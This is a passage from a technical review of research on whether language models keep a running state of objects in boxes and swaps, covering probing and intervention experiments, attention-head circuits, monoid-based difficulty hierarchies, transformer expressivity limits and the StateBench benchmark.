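The two models differ most on the last test. CodeLlama-13B left out the returned object in 62% of texts, while Llama-3.1-70B left it out in 1%. If the larger model suppressed every object that a "remove" sentence had named, it should have failed this test too.

The example doesn't strictly require the larger model to keep the events in order. The peach leaves Box 1 and returns in Box 0, so a model that tied each removal to its box could answer correctly without registering which sentence came first. But such a model would also pass the first two tests, and Llama-3.1-70B failed them in 49% and 27% of texts.

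In the third test, unlike the first two, the sentence that places the object in the queried box comes after the removal. The larger model therefore seems to let a later "put" override an earlier "remove", which requires some sensitivity to order.

This sensitivity needn't come from a running state. The causal mask lets tokens in the later sentence take in information from the earlier one, so "peach" in "Put the peach in Box 0" could carry a signal that cancels the tag. The search at the last token could also favour the latest mention. When every sentence names the object it affects, the most recent sentence about the peach is enough to locate it.

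A sharper test would use one box and present the same two sentences in both orders. After "Put the peach into Box 0. Remove the peach from Box 0", the box no longer contains the peach, but after the reverse order it does. If a tag alone suppressed the peach, the model would give the same answer in both cases. A model that simply followed the latest mention would answer both correctly, so passing the test would show only that order affects the answer, not that the model keeps a table.

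The interventions suggest that CodeLlama-13B also has trouble with order. Erasing the tag restored the returned object in only 24% of its failures, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the need to order several operations, something erasing a tag can't do. The corresponding 50% for Llama-3.1-70B means little because the model failed on about 1% of 300 texts, or at most four.

### The older case for a running state

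The best-known evidence that models do update their record comes from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), whose beaker results Kim and Schuster later re-examined. The paper proposed that language models represent the current properties and relations of each thing in a story, and that these representations change as the story does.

The study used two models, BART and T5, and two kinds of text. In Alchemy, the text lists the contents of seven beakers, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. In TextWorld, a player explores rooms in a text adventure, opening containers and picking up objects. The researchers further trained the models to continue such texts, then trained linear probes to classify statements such as "the second beaker has 2 red".

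| | Alchemy: single beakers | Alchemy: all beakers | TextWorld: single items | TextWorld: complete states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Assuming nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

In Alchemy, the researchers read each beaker's final contents from the words that introduced it. The colour word in the beaker's description gave the best results, while words describing other beakers were of little use. This looks like a table with one entry for each beaker.

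They then edited these entries. Two texts began with the same beakers, but the first beaker was then drained in one text and the second beaker in the other. The researchers took the activations from the text where the first beaker was drained and replaced only the ones at the second beaker's description, using the matching activations from the other text. Neither text described both beakers as empty. If the activations act as a table, the model should now write instructions that make sense when both beakers are empty.

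| Activations the model used | BART: consistent with both being empty | T5: consistent with both being empty |
|---|---|---|
| First beaker drained | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Second beaker drained | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Combination of the two | 57.7% | 75.4% |

This is causal evidence, which the probes alone could not provide. The activations at a beaker's description do influence what the model writes next.

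But the design of BART and T5 limits what this shows about a running state. Their encoders read the whole text in both directions, so the representation of "the second beaker has 2 red" can include information from an instruction that comes several sentences later. The causal mask in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B prevents this. And when a sentence is added to the text, the encoder processes all of it again. It ends up with a record of the current contents, but it doesn't carry that record from one sentence to the next.

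The editing experiment also tests only an easy kind of change. In each text, the amount drained from one beaker equals the amount given for it in the opening description, so matching two numbers is enough to identify the beaker as empty. The activations at the second beaker might hold a tag meaning "drained", much like the tag for a removed object, and the edit would have had the same effect. Kim and Schuster found that the probes on Alchemy failed on almost all cases that required following a change, and report similar problems in the study's other experiments.

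TextWorld seems to support the hypothesis better, since the probes recovered about half of the complete states. But always guessing the most common state for each item was right for 81.8% of items. The state information was also much less tied to particular words. Reading an item's state from mentions of a different item reduced accuracy by only about one to three points, so in this setting the activations don't form a table with one place per item.

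Li and colleagues acknowledge that their edits do not show whether the models' mistakes come from errors in these internal states. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that training a model on the true state alongside the Alchemy text improved both its state predictions and its language modelling. The state the model formed from text alone was evidently incomplete.

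### What the failed probes can rule out

Belinkov warned that a successful probe may detect information the model doesn't use. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't read. Tang and colleagues' global probes are linear, so they would miss a table in which the direction for "the apple is in Box 2" depended on what else was in Box 2. Each probe also reads only one token, so they would miss a table spread over several tokens.

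The local probes make the negative result more convincing, because the same kind of probe, reading the same vector, does find the contents of the queried box. If the model kept a table of all seven boxes, it would have to encode one box in a way that a linear probe can read and the other six in a way that it can't. This is possible, since the model is about to name the contents of only one box and doesn't immediately need the rest. But the tag experiments also suggest that there is no such table, and they don't rely on a failed probe. If the model used an up-to-date table, removing a pill from Box 0 should not make it lose a different pill from Box 3.

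A more serious limit is that the models did badly under the conditions of the probing experiments. With one operation on the queried box, CodeLlama-13B gave exactly the right contents in 5.1% of cases, or 12.6% if empty boxes are left out. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8%. With instructions and two worked examples, the larger model's score rose to 91.3%, but the researchers didn't run the global probes in that setting. The probes therefore show that a model that often fails has no readable table, but one that succeeds nine times out of ten might work differently.

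Some evidence suggests that worked examples change the model's method. In CodeLlama-13B, removing an object from one box also affected objects in neighbouring boxes, as if the removal had an imprecise position. With two worked examples, this effect largely disappeared in CodeLlama-13B but remained in Gemma-2-9B.

Some of these findings have been tested on more models than others. Tang and colleagues repeated their ranking test on Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models and mostly found that removing something from one box affected answers about another. The effect also appeared in models trained on little code, such as Mistral-7B. But the probes for a running state cover only CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, both well behind current models.

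The box task may encourage models to search the text, because every sentence states the change outright. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) objects that readers of ordinary stories update their picture of events from things the text only implies. It tests models on natural narratives and reports success in models far smaller than the earlier box experiments seemed to require. These results measure only the models' answers, so they don't show whether the small models search the text or keep a state.

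Language models can carry forward a running quantity that appears nowhere in the text. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave models long strings of identical items to count. No single item holds the total, so the models can't look it up. In three open-weight models, they replaced the activations at the last eight to twelve items with those from a string of a different length. The models then often continued from the other string's total, and did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma-4-26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b.

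They applied the same edit to Gemma-4-26B on stories in which objects swap places. The second text differed in an earlier swap, but they transplanted only the activations at the last swap. The model's answers about locations moved towards the second text's outcome in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% for a control edit. When asked about the earlier swap itself, the model still reported it correctly every time. The tokens of the last swap must therefore have held some of the consequences of the earlier swap, which would not be expected if the model only searched back through the text at the end.

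The effect is modest, since the control edit also changed many answers, and it comes from one model. The effect also disappeared in 38 of 39 cases when the model could reason in writing, because the model then reread the story and worked out the locations again. But in Dai and Fan's stories, unlike the box texts, an object's new place after a swap depends on where the other object was, and this difference may matter.

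## What happens when two boxes swap contents?

The operations that Tang and colleagues studied all name an object, so a model can tag the object's name as "there" or "removed". A sentence like "Swap the contents of Box R and Box S" names only boxes, so a model has to connect it with what it read earlier about both boxes. The same is true of Kim and Schuster's instruction to move the contents of a box without naming them.

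In June 2026, researchers reported experiments on this case in Gemma-2-9B and three other models, Gemma-12B, Llama-3B and Llama-8B. Their texts work like this simplified one:

> Box R contains the rabbit, Box S contains the sock, and Box T contains the toy. Swap the contents of Box R and Box S. Which item does Box R contain? Answer:

The right answer is "sock". In the opening sentence, Box R and the rabbit share binding ID 0, Box S and the sock share ID 1, and Box T and the toy share ID 2. Without the swap, the model could answer by finding the object with the same ID as the box in the question, which is the last step of the scheme Feng and Steinhardt described. After the swap, this lookup would give "rabbit".

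### Rewriting the bindings or redirecting the search

The researchers compared two ways a model might handle the swap. One is to rewrite the bindings when it reads the swap sentence, so that Box R now goes with the sock and Box S with the rabbit. The causal mask prevents the model from changing anything at the original tokens, so it would have to write the new pairs at the swap sentence or later.

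Alternatively, the model might leave the original bindings alone and change only the search. When the question names Box R, the model takes that box's ID, 0, turns it into 1 because of the swap, and looks for the object with ID 1. If the swap involves the boxes with IDs $i$ and $j$, the remapping function $\pi$ exchanges those two IDs and leaves every other ID as it was:

$$\pi(i) = j, \qquad \pi(j) = i, \qquad \pi(m) = m \;\text{ for every other ID } m$$

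The answer is the object whose original ID is $\pi(k)$, where $k$ is the ID of the box in the question. In the example, $i = 0$ and $j = 1$:

| Box in the question | Original ID | ID after remapping | Object found |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | sock |
| S | 1 | 0 | rabbit |
| T | 2 | 2 | toy |

In the cloakroom analogy, rewriting would mean pinning new tickets to the coats. Remapping would mean leaving the coats and tickets alone and adding a note at the counter that tickets 0 and 1 have been swapped. Both methods would produce the same answers, so the researchers had to look inside the models to tell them apart.

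### After the swap, or at the answer?

The researchers first traced where information affects the answer. They wrote pairs of texts that differed in one word, either an object or one of two boxes, and ran interchange interventions at one token and layer at a time. If the model rewrote its bindings, the new pairing should affect the answer from the swap sentence onwards, whereas if it remapped the ID, the object should keep its original binding until the search at the end. The researchers concluded that the model preserves the original object representations and uses information about the swap to redirect the search.

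A more direct test compared two tokens, the full stop after the swap sentence and the colon after "Answer". Suppose a second text swaps Box R with Box T instead:

| Question about | Boxes R and S swap | Boxes R and T swap |
|---|---|---|
| Box R | sock | toy |
| Box S | rabbit | sock |
| Box T | toy | rabbit |

All three answers differ between the texts. If the full stop held a complete, up-to-date table, copying its activations from the second text into the first should move all three answers towards the right-hand column. The researchers asked about each box in turn and found an effect for only one, which they call the referenced box. Copying the activations at the colon had a stronger effect and worked for all the boxes.

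The result at the colon is unsurprising, because by then the model has read the question and may already have found much of the answer. The limited effect at the full stop is more informative. If only the answer about Box R changed, the model would place the toy in both Box R and Box T, which can't happen in a consistent table.

But a table might be spread over several tokens, and this test replaced only one. When Dai and Fan tried to transplant a running count in gpt-oss-20b, replacing the activations at the last one, two or four items had no effect, but replacing them at the last eight transferred the count. A test that replaced the whole swap sentence would be better at ruling out a table.

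### A small circuit for swaps

The researchers then used the method Prakash and colleagues used on static texts to find the attention heads responsible for the answer. In Gemma-2-9B they kept 38 of 672 heads, in four groups. They named each group for its apparent role: one swap position transmitter, nine position updaters, 17 dereferencers (after the programming term for following a pointer) and 11 answer retrievers. One head belongs to two groups. No head met the criterion for a fifth group, the binding anchors.

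Gemma-2-9B still answered 89% of questions correctly with only these heads intact. The table compares each model's circuit with the full model and with an equal number of randomly chosen heads. The last column shows how far the correct object's score was ahead of the other candidates' on average.

| Model | Heads kept | Accuracy: full model | Accuracy: circuit | Accuracy: random heads | Lead of the right object: full model, circuit |
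|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 8.87, 2.76 |
| Gemma-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 17.83, 14.10 |
| Llama-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.84, 2.32 |
| Llama-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 4.72, 3.70 |

The random heads do about as well as guessing among three objects. In Gemma-2-9B, the circuit usually picks the right object, but by less than a third of the full model's margin, so heads outside the circuit must also contribute a good deal.

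### Do the heads carry a place or a word?

A circuit's accuracy doesn't show what its heads pass on, so the researchers copied the activity of one group of heads from a second text into the first. The answer to the second text was "egg", and the egg had ID 0 there, as the rabbit did in the first text. The copied activity should raise the score for "rabbit" if the heads carry a pointer to ID 0, and for "egg" if they carry the word itself.

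In Gemma-2-9B, the dereferencers raised the score for "rabbit" by 6.79 and for "egg" by only 0.26. They therefore carry information about where to look, like the pointers in the lookbacks Prakash and colleagues found. The answer retrievers raised the score for "rabbit" by 2.17 and slightly lowered the score for "egg", so they may also help choose where to look.

Dereferencers played the same role in Gemma-12B and Llama-8B, but not clearly in Llama-3B. Outside Gemma-2-9B, the answer retrievers were more likely to carry the word. This resembles the division between position transmitters and value fetchers in static texts.

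The pointer test supports part of the remapping account because it shows that the search still leads to an object's original place in the text, but it doesn't show when the pointer changed. A model could store "Box R now goes with ID 1" at the swap sentence, copy that ID to the question, and then use the same dereferencers to find the sock. Only the comparison between the full stop and the colon gives direct evidence about when the pointer changed.

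### Shifting the query and the keys

If a dereferencer finds the sock by matching IDs, the query at the colon and the key at "sock" should both contain ID 1. The researchers tested this by changing the IDs in the queries or the keys. They averaged the heads' query vectors over 100 texts with random words, separately for each ID the model had to retrieve, and did the same for the keys at the boxes and objects. They then added the difference between two averages to the queries or keys to turn one ID into another. This applied Feng and Steinhardt's method inside the attention heads.

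| What the researchers shift | ID in the query | ID in the key at "sock" | ID in the key at "rabbit" | Where attention should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | sock |
| Query | 0 | 1 | 0 | rabbit |
| Keys | 1 | 0 | 1 | rabbit |
| Query and keys | 0 | 0 | 1 | sock |

As with Feng and Steinhardt's double swap, shifting both should cancel out, because the query and the key at "sock" match again.

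The next table shows how each shift changed attention, averaged over 300 texts. Each number is the change in the logarithm of the ratio of attention to the wrong pair (the box and object with the other ID) to attention to the right pair. A value of 2.66 means the ratio grew about fourteenfold.

| Model | Random direction | Query | Keys | Query and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
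| Gemma-12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma-2-9B fits the prediction well. Either shift alone moved attention towards the wrong pair, and the two together left it almost where it started. Even the query shift, though, changed which pair got the most attention in only 47% of texts. The answer scores didn't recover quite as fully as attention did. The query shift alone moved them towards the wrong object by 4.25 and the key shift alone by 3.51. Both together still moved them by 1.57, compared with 0.48 for a random direction.

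The researchers also shifted the keys at the boxes and the objects separately. In Gemma-2-9B, shifting only the boxes' keys redirected attention but changed the answer scores by just 0.04, while shifting only the objects' keys changed them by 4.35. Both Llama models showed the same contrast. This makes sense if the head copies the answer from the object's token, since attending to a different box would not retrieve a different object.

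### A shared strategy with different machinery?

In the Llama models, shifting the keys redirected attention, but shifting the query didn't, and adding the query shift to the key shift didn't cancel the effect. Llama-3B often gets these questions wrong, but its weaker performance doesn't seem to explain the result, because repeating the test with only the questions it had answered correctly hardly changed the numbers.

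They conclude that the models may share the strategy of remapping at answer time but implement it differently, with the Llama models storing the binding information mainly in the keys. But attention depends on the product of a query and a key, so changing the keys can redirect it only if the query already matches one key better than another. The query in a Llama model must therefore contain some relevant information, even if the averaged vectors failed to capture it. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes each ID corresponds to a simple direction and may underestimate a mechanism that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces.

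The evidence for a contrast between the two model families also comes largely from Gemma-2-9B. The effects in Gemma-12B have the predicted signs but are about a tenth as large or smaller. The query shift changed the most-attended pair in 4% of texts, compared with 8% for a random direction. Because this effect is so small, cancelling it is weak evidence of matching.

Four models are too few to show how general the strategy is, and the main texts are easy, with three boxes, single-token objects and one swap. The researchers repeated the information-flow and full-stop tests with five boxes and a second swap as a distraction, but they left open whether the circuit itself extends to longer texts. A list of three also suits a search by position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional signal becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists, so turning "tenth" into "fourteenth" might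 work much less well than turning "first" into "second".

### Is a stored instruction an update?

Replacing the activations at the full stop after the swap sentence changes the later answer scores for at least one box, so the model stores something there before it processes the question. Stored information doesn't always affect answers. Bogdan and Lindsey found that later tokens can contain facts about an earlier character that the model doesn't use when asked for them.

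The researchers suggest that the full stop probably encodes the swap itself rather than the resulting contents of the boxes. On that reading, the model stores an instruction such as "for Box R, look where Box S was". This instruction is less than a running state because it doesn't represent the whole situation. It also isn't a state register, because the next swap would add another instruction elsewhere in the key-value cache instead of revising this one.

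The model does make a kind of update before the question: it stores the swap instruction, but puts off working out the consequences. Some databases similarly append each change to a log and work out the current contents only when someone needs them. The log changes with every input, and together with the original data it determines every later answer.

An instruction can be a complete state if it covers every box. The full function $\pi$ mentions no objects, but together with the opening sentence it determines the contents of all three boxes. A model that kept $\pi$ in one place and revised it after each swap would therefore have a state register, even if it never moved its representation of the rabbit. The local effect at the full stop counts against a complete $\pi$ at that token, because replacing a complete $\pi$ should also have changed the answers about the other boxes.

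After a single swap, a log and a revised $\pi$ have the same content, but they differ after a second. Suppose the text next swaps Box S with Box T, so that Box T ends up with the rabbit. When it reaches the question, a model with a log would have to work backwards through the swaps, from T to S and then from S to R. A model that revised $\pi$ would store the direct link from T to R as it read the second swap.

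Dai and Fan's transplants in Gemma-4-26B bear on this difference. In their first design, they took two histories that differed in the last swap and transplanted the second history's activations at that sentence into the first. All 144 answers about the affected objects changed to fit the second history. But when they asked what the last swap had been, the model's answer was always the second history's swap. The edit had in effect replaced the sentence, so they discarded the design. The full-stop test in the box experiments has a similar weakness, because its local effect could come from a changed record of which boxes the sentence mentioned.

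The design they kept avoids this problem because only the first swap differed. A bare instruction stored at the last swap would be identical in both histories, so the shift in the model's answers suggests that the model had partly merged the two swaps. The effect was clearest with three objects and a different first swap in the second history. In that case, 56% of answers matched the second history after the transplant, compared with 16% when the researchers wrote the model's own activations back.

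In histories with four or five objects, the gain over this control was only 8 to 17 percentage points. The control rate was higher when the second history left out the first swap, probably because a model that does not account for that swap gives the same answer. Replacing the cache for the entire history moved 65% to 92% of answers. Much of the information that determined the objects' locations therefore lay outside the last sentence.

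## Which changes can look-up handle, and which need updates to be composed?

After one swap, a model can find the right object by redirecting a single search. After two swaps that share a box, it has to combine the swaps to locate the object. Values in computer programs span the same range, from those a reader can look up directly to those she has to work out through other changes.

### Constants, variables, counters and swaps

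If a program sets `x = 5` and never changes x again, a reader can get the value of x by finding that one line. If the program instead sets `x = 7` later, two lines match and the reader needs the later one, but can still ignore the earlier one.

A line such as `x = x + 1` gives a change instead of a value. The reader has to go back to the last line that set x outright and add up every increment since then, but the order of addition doesn't matter because no increment affects the size of another.

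With swaps, one change does affect how she should read another. Suppose Boxes 0, 1 and 2 hold a, b and c, and a text swaps first Boxes 0 and 1, then Boxes 1 and 2:

| | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | a | b | c |
| After swapping 0 and 1 | b | a | c |
| After swapping 1 and 2 | b | c | a |

The reader can find out what Box 2 holds without drawing the table by tracing the swaps backwards. Box 2 got its object from Box 1 in the last swap, and Box 1 got it from Box 0 in the first, so Box 2 holds a. She has to trace the last swap before she knows which box to follow through the first. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the remapping functions for the two swaps, the object started in Box $\pi_1(\pi_2(2)) = \pi_1(1) = 0$.

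She could also compose the two swaps into one rule that moves the contents of Box 1 to Box 0, those of Box 2 to Box 1, and those of Box 0 to Box 2, whatever the boxes held at the start. With eight swaps, she could compose neighbouring pairs, then pair up the four results, then compose the last two, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. She can group the swaps in any way without changing the result, as long as she keeps them in order. If the text swapped Boxes 1 and 2 first, Box 2 would end up with b.

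### Finite monoids and four levels of difficulty

The possible rearrangements of the three boxes form a finite monoid. A monoid is a set with an operation for combining any two members, which here means doing one rearrangement after another. The result must not depend on how the combinations are grouped, and one member must leave any other unchanged when combined with it. Swaps of three boxes generate six rearrangements, including the one that leaves every box in place. Every finite automaton also has a finite monoid. As *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (2025) explains, each input acts as a function from states to states, and composing these functions in all possible ways gives the monoid.

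Tracking a state then means solving what mathematicians call the word problem, which is to find the single update that has the same effect as applying a sequence of updates $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n$ in order. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) gives the example of a light switch, where it only matters whether the number of flips is even or odd.

Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, sort these monoids into four levels. They rely on Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that a cascade of simple machines can simulate any finite monoid. In a cascade, each machine's reaction to an input can depend on the current state of the machines before it. The levels differ in which machines the cascade needs.

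| Level | Example in a program | Machines in the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | a constant | flags that can be set but never reset |
| Aperiodic | a variable that later lines set to new values | flip-flops, which keep the latest of two values |
| Soluble | a counter that returns to 0 after reaching its maximum | flip-flops, and counters modulo a prime number |
| General finite | swaps among many variables | flip-flops and any simple groups |

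Each level includes the ones above it in the table. A simple group is a set of reversible updates that doesn't break down into smaller groups. Counters modulo a prime are the easiest simple groups.

The exact condition for an r-trivial monoid $M$ is that for all updates $x$ and $y$,

$$xM = yM \;\Rightarrow\; x = y$$

where $xM$ is the set of all results reachable by doing $x$ and then any further update. A variable that can switch between 5 and 7 fails the condition, since "set x to 5" and "set x to 7" are different updates from which a program can reach the same results. For the automaton, the condition means that it never returns to a state it has left.

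In an aperiodic monoid, repeating an update eventually stops making a difference. For example, setting x to 5 twice has the same effect as setting it once. Repeating a swap keeps alternating between two arrangements, so a task with swaps can't be aperiodic.

### Three, four and five items

Swaps seem to require tracing or composing, but with three boxes two counters are enough. Number the objects a, b and c as 0, 1 and 2. After any series of swaps, the number of the object in Box $p$ is

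$$k + d\,p \pmod 3$$

where $k = 0$ and $d = 1$ at the start, and each swap of Boxes $i$ and $j$ changes them to

$$k \leftarrow k + d\,(i+j), \qquad d \leftarrow -d.$$

In the example, swapping Boxes 0 and 1 gives $k = 1$ and $d = -1$. Swapping Boxes 1 and 2 then gives $k = 1 - 3 = -2$, which equals 1 modulo 3, and $d = 1$. Box 2 therefore holds object $1 + 2 = 3$, which equals 0 modulo 3, so the answer is again a.

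The sign $d$ depends only on whether the number of earlier swaps is even or odd, and $k$ is a sum with alternating signs. A model can compute both without following an object from box to box, so it could answer correctly after many swaps of three boxes by counting. The single-swap circuit in Gemma-2-9B doesn't need to combine swaps.

A cascade of three counters modulo 2 and one modulo 3 can track swaps of four items, so these swaps are still soluble. No cascade of counters and flip-flops can track swaps of five items. All 120 rearrangements of five items form the group $S_5$, and the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce form the simple group $A_5$.

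The hardest case also begins at five objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that any other problem of tracking finitely many states can be converted into tracking rearrangements of five or more objects. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following any fixed number of objects (at least five) through a video is at least as hard as the word problem for $S_5$.

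Asking about only one item doesn't make the problem easier. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, a system that can always say where the fifth of five balls ends up has to solve the word problem for $S_5$. Delaying the computation until the question is asked therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty.

Kim and Schuster's instruction to move the contents of a box also reaches the highest level. Three such moves through an empty box swap the contents of two others. If one of their seven boxes is empty, a series of these moves can put the contents of the other six in any order.

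### The limit on a fixed number of layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the text. If it traced one swap per layer, it would run out of layers in a long enough text. Composing swaps in pairs takes far fewer rounds, but the number still grows with the number of swaps.

Whether there is a way round this is a question about circuits, networks of simple logical gates. The class TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using gates that count any number of inputs. In the class NC¹, each gate has only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, describe earlier proofs that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, even if their numerical precision grows polynomially with the length of the text.

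The word problem for $S_5$ is among the hardest in NC¹, so a transformer that solved it at every length would show that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. Most researchers believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) therefore says only that transformers "probably cannot" solve such problems, even though a finite automaton can.

The limit applies to a single pass through a network that has to work for texts of every length. A deep enough transformer can handle all texts up to a given length, and Yang and colleagues cite proofs that depth growing with the logarithm of the length is enough for every finite automaton. A model that reasons in writing can also use more than one pass, writing down each state and continuing from there. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that transformers that reason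 this way tracked states in $A_5$, including on inputs unlike those in training.

For the levels below, Petty and colleagues prove that a transformer can solve every soluble problem if its attention divides its weight equally among the best matches and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. To find the latest value, the transformer adds a small bonus to later tokens so that attention selects the last match. To count modulo $p$, it counts how often each possible increment has occurred, then reduces these counts modulo $p$ in later layers.

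In this construction, a cascade of $k$ machines, $r$ of them counters, needs $k + 7r$ layers. So 16 layers are enough for any number of swaps among three boxes, and 32 are enough for four boxes. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the soluble problems are also the only finite-state problems that this kind of transformer can solve.

### Finding the latest match

With less precision, an idealised transformer may not even be able to find the latest value of a variable. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, studied transformers with ordinary soft attention, fixed precision and no position encodings, which get information about order only from the causal mask. They proved that these transformers can solve exactly the r-trivial problems. Such a model can test whether something occurred earlier in the text and combine these tests, for instance to check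 that a "remove" came before a "put".

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers of this kind on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The table shows the best result from 15 runs.

| Task | Level | Transformer | LSTM (a recurrent network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the first symbol | r-trivial | 100% | 100% |
| Check the last symbol | aperiodic | 64.8% | 100% |
| Check whether a count is even | soluble | 52.1% | 100% |

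*Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) explains why the first and last symbols are not equally easy to find. It compares two kinds of transformer whose attention picks a single best match. When several tokens match equally well, one kind picks the leftmost and the other the rightmost. Transformers with the leftmost rule can solve exactly the r-trivial problems, while those with the rightmost rule can solve all the aperiodic ones. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) had already found the result for the rightmost rule.

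A transformer that picks the rightmost match can find the leftmost in two steps. Each token first checks whether there is a match before it, and the transformer then picks the only match with none before it. A transformer that picks the leftmost match can't find the rightmost in the same way, because the causal mask prevents a token from containing information about whether another match comes later.

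Jerad and colleagues point out that at fixed precision, soft attention and attention that averages over the best matches are only as powerful as the leftmost rule. With logarithmic precision, averaging attention can solve all soluble problems, which puts it two levels higher on the hierarchy. We therefore can't use the theorems to place an actual model on the hierarchy without making assumptions about its arithmetic.

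Actual models also have position encodings, which can make recent tokens easier to find. This may help a model find the latest match, but it doesn't guarantee success. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, using strings of 512 symbols. A "write" instruction sets a bit, an "ignore" instruction comes with a bit that doesn't count, and after a "read" instruction the model must give the last bit written. They show that a two-layer transformer can represent the task, but the ones they trained kept making occasional errors when the share of "ignore" instructions was unusually high or low. Methods that made attention more selective reduced the errors about tenfold but never to zero. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs.

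One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that soft attention spreads its weight more thinly as a text gets longer. They also show that even attention that puts all its weight on a single token can select the wrong one, unless training sets the model's parameters in a very particular way.

Yang and colleagues studied which tasks a transformer can learn from short strings and still perform on long ones. Earlier evidence suggested that these are the tasks that can be written in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. They proved exactly which problems with finitely many states C-RASP can express. It can express every r-trivial problem and some of the aperiodic ones, but not the flip-flop.

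They then trained small transformers without position encodings on 125 tasks, using strings of up to 50 symbols. On tasks in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect on much longer strings, but on the others it usually collapsed soon after 50 symbols. For each task, they tried up to 1,000 random starting points until five runs fitted the short strings perfectly, and the main comparison shows the best of these five. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the best training runs than about typical ones.

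### StateBench

Petty and colleagues also built a benchmark called StateBench, which tests all four levels with closely matched programs. Each program has 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables. Some of its lines set a variable to a new number, and others swap two variables by way of a temporary one. The researchers then derive three easier programs from the same source by changing the lines. Suppose a program starts with 8 in variable a and 11 in variable b, and its next line copies b into a:

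| Level | Version of the line |
|---|---|
| General finite | set a to the value of b |
| Soluble | add 3 to a |
| Aperiodic | set a to 11 |
| r-trivial | set a to 8, its initial value |

In the r-trivial version, every line about `a` gives the same number, so any of them is enough to find the answer. All four versions have assignments in the same places, so differences in a model's scores shouldn't come merely from the program's length or layout.

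Soluble and general finite programs also depend on far more of their lines than r-trivial and aperiodic programs do. Petty and colleagues measured the share of steps at which a change to a variable could affect the final result. The median was 0.08 for r-trivial and aperiodic programs, 0.76 for soluble ones and 0.75 for general finite ones. Samples of ordinary Python code clustered at both the low and high extremes.

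The "general finite" label overstates the complexity of some of the programs. With two or four variables, the swaps generate a soluble group, so only the programs with 8 or 16 variables go beyond the soluble level. The temporary variable doesn't add a fifth item to rearrange, because each copying step overwrites a value.

Petty and colleagues trained models with 275 million parameters on programs of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on programs of up to 64,000. The transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic programs well at the training lengths. Without position encodings, they got worse as soon as programs exceeded those lengths. With rotary encodings, they continued to perform well up to about ten times the training length. They didn't fully learn the general finite programs even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNets, which are recurrent networks that rewrite a stored state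 as they read, generalised perfectly on the three lower levels and learned the general finite programs at the training lengths.

The theory explains only part of this. A transformer without position encodings should be able to handle r-trivial programs of any length, and Li and Cotterell's transformers did handle simple r-trivial tasks at more than ten times their training length. Here, however, such transformers failed just beyond the training range. The theory shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

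The researchers also tested pretrained open models without training them on StateBench. Each model chose among five possible final states, so guessing would score 20%. Each program came in six formats, such as code, spreadsheet cells or people moving between rooms, and the researchers report each model's score on its best format. Most models did well on r-trivial programs. On aperiodic programs, the two models with seven billion parameters, Olmo-3 and a version of it with recurrent layers, reached only about 90%, and accuracy fell further in longer texts. On general finite programs, every model scored at chance at every length.

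Changing the format could matter as much as changing the level. On r-trivial programs, small models were almost perfect when the text described "magic numbers" hidden among unrelated sentences, but close to chance when it described spreadsheet cells. Low scores can therefore reflect trouble reading the instructions as well as tracking the state.

Four frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to write out the final values instead of choosing from a list. All four did well on r-trivial and aperiodic programs. On soluble and general finite programs, their performance fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

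These failures don't directly confirm the circuit limit. The frontier models also failed on the soluble programs, which an idealised transformer with enough precision can handle. Petty and colleagues describe these as reasoning models, and the limit on a single pass doesn't apply to a model that can write down intermediate states. For long texts, the greater obstacle may be tracking every increment or swap without a mistake.

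### Is static binding a write-once problem?

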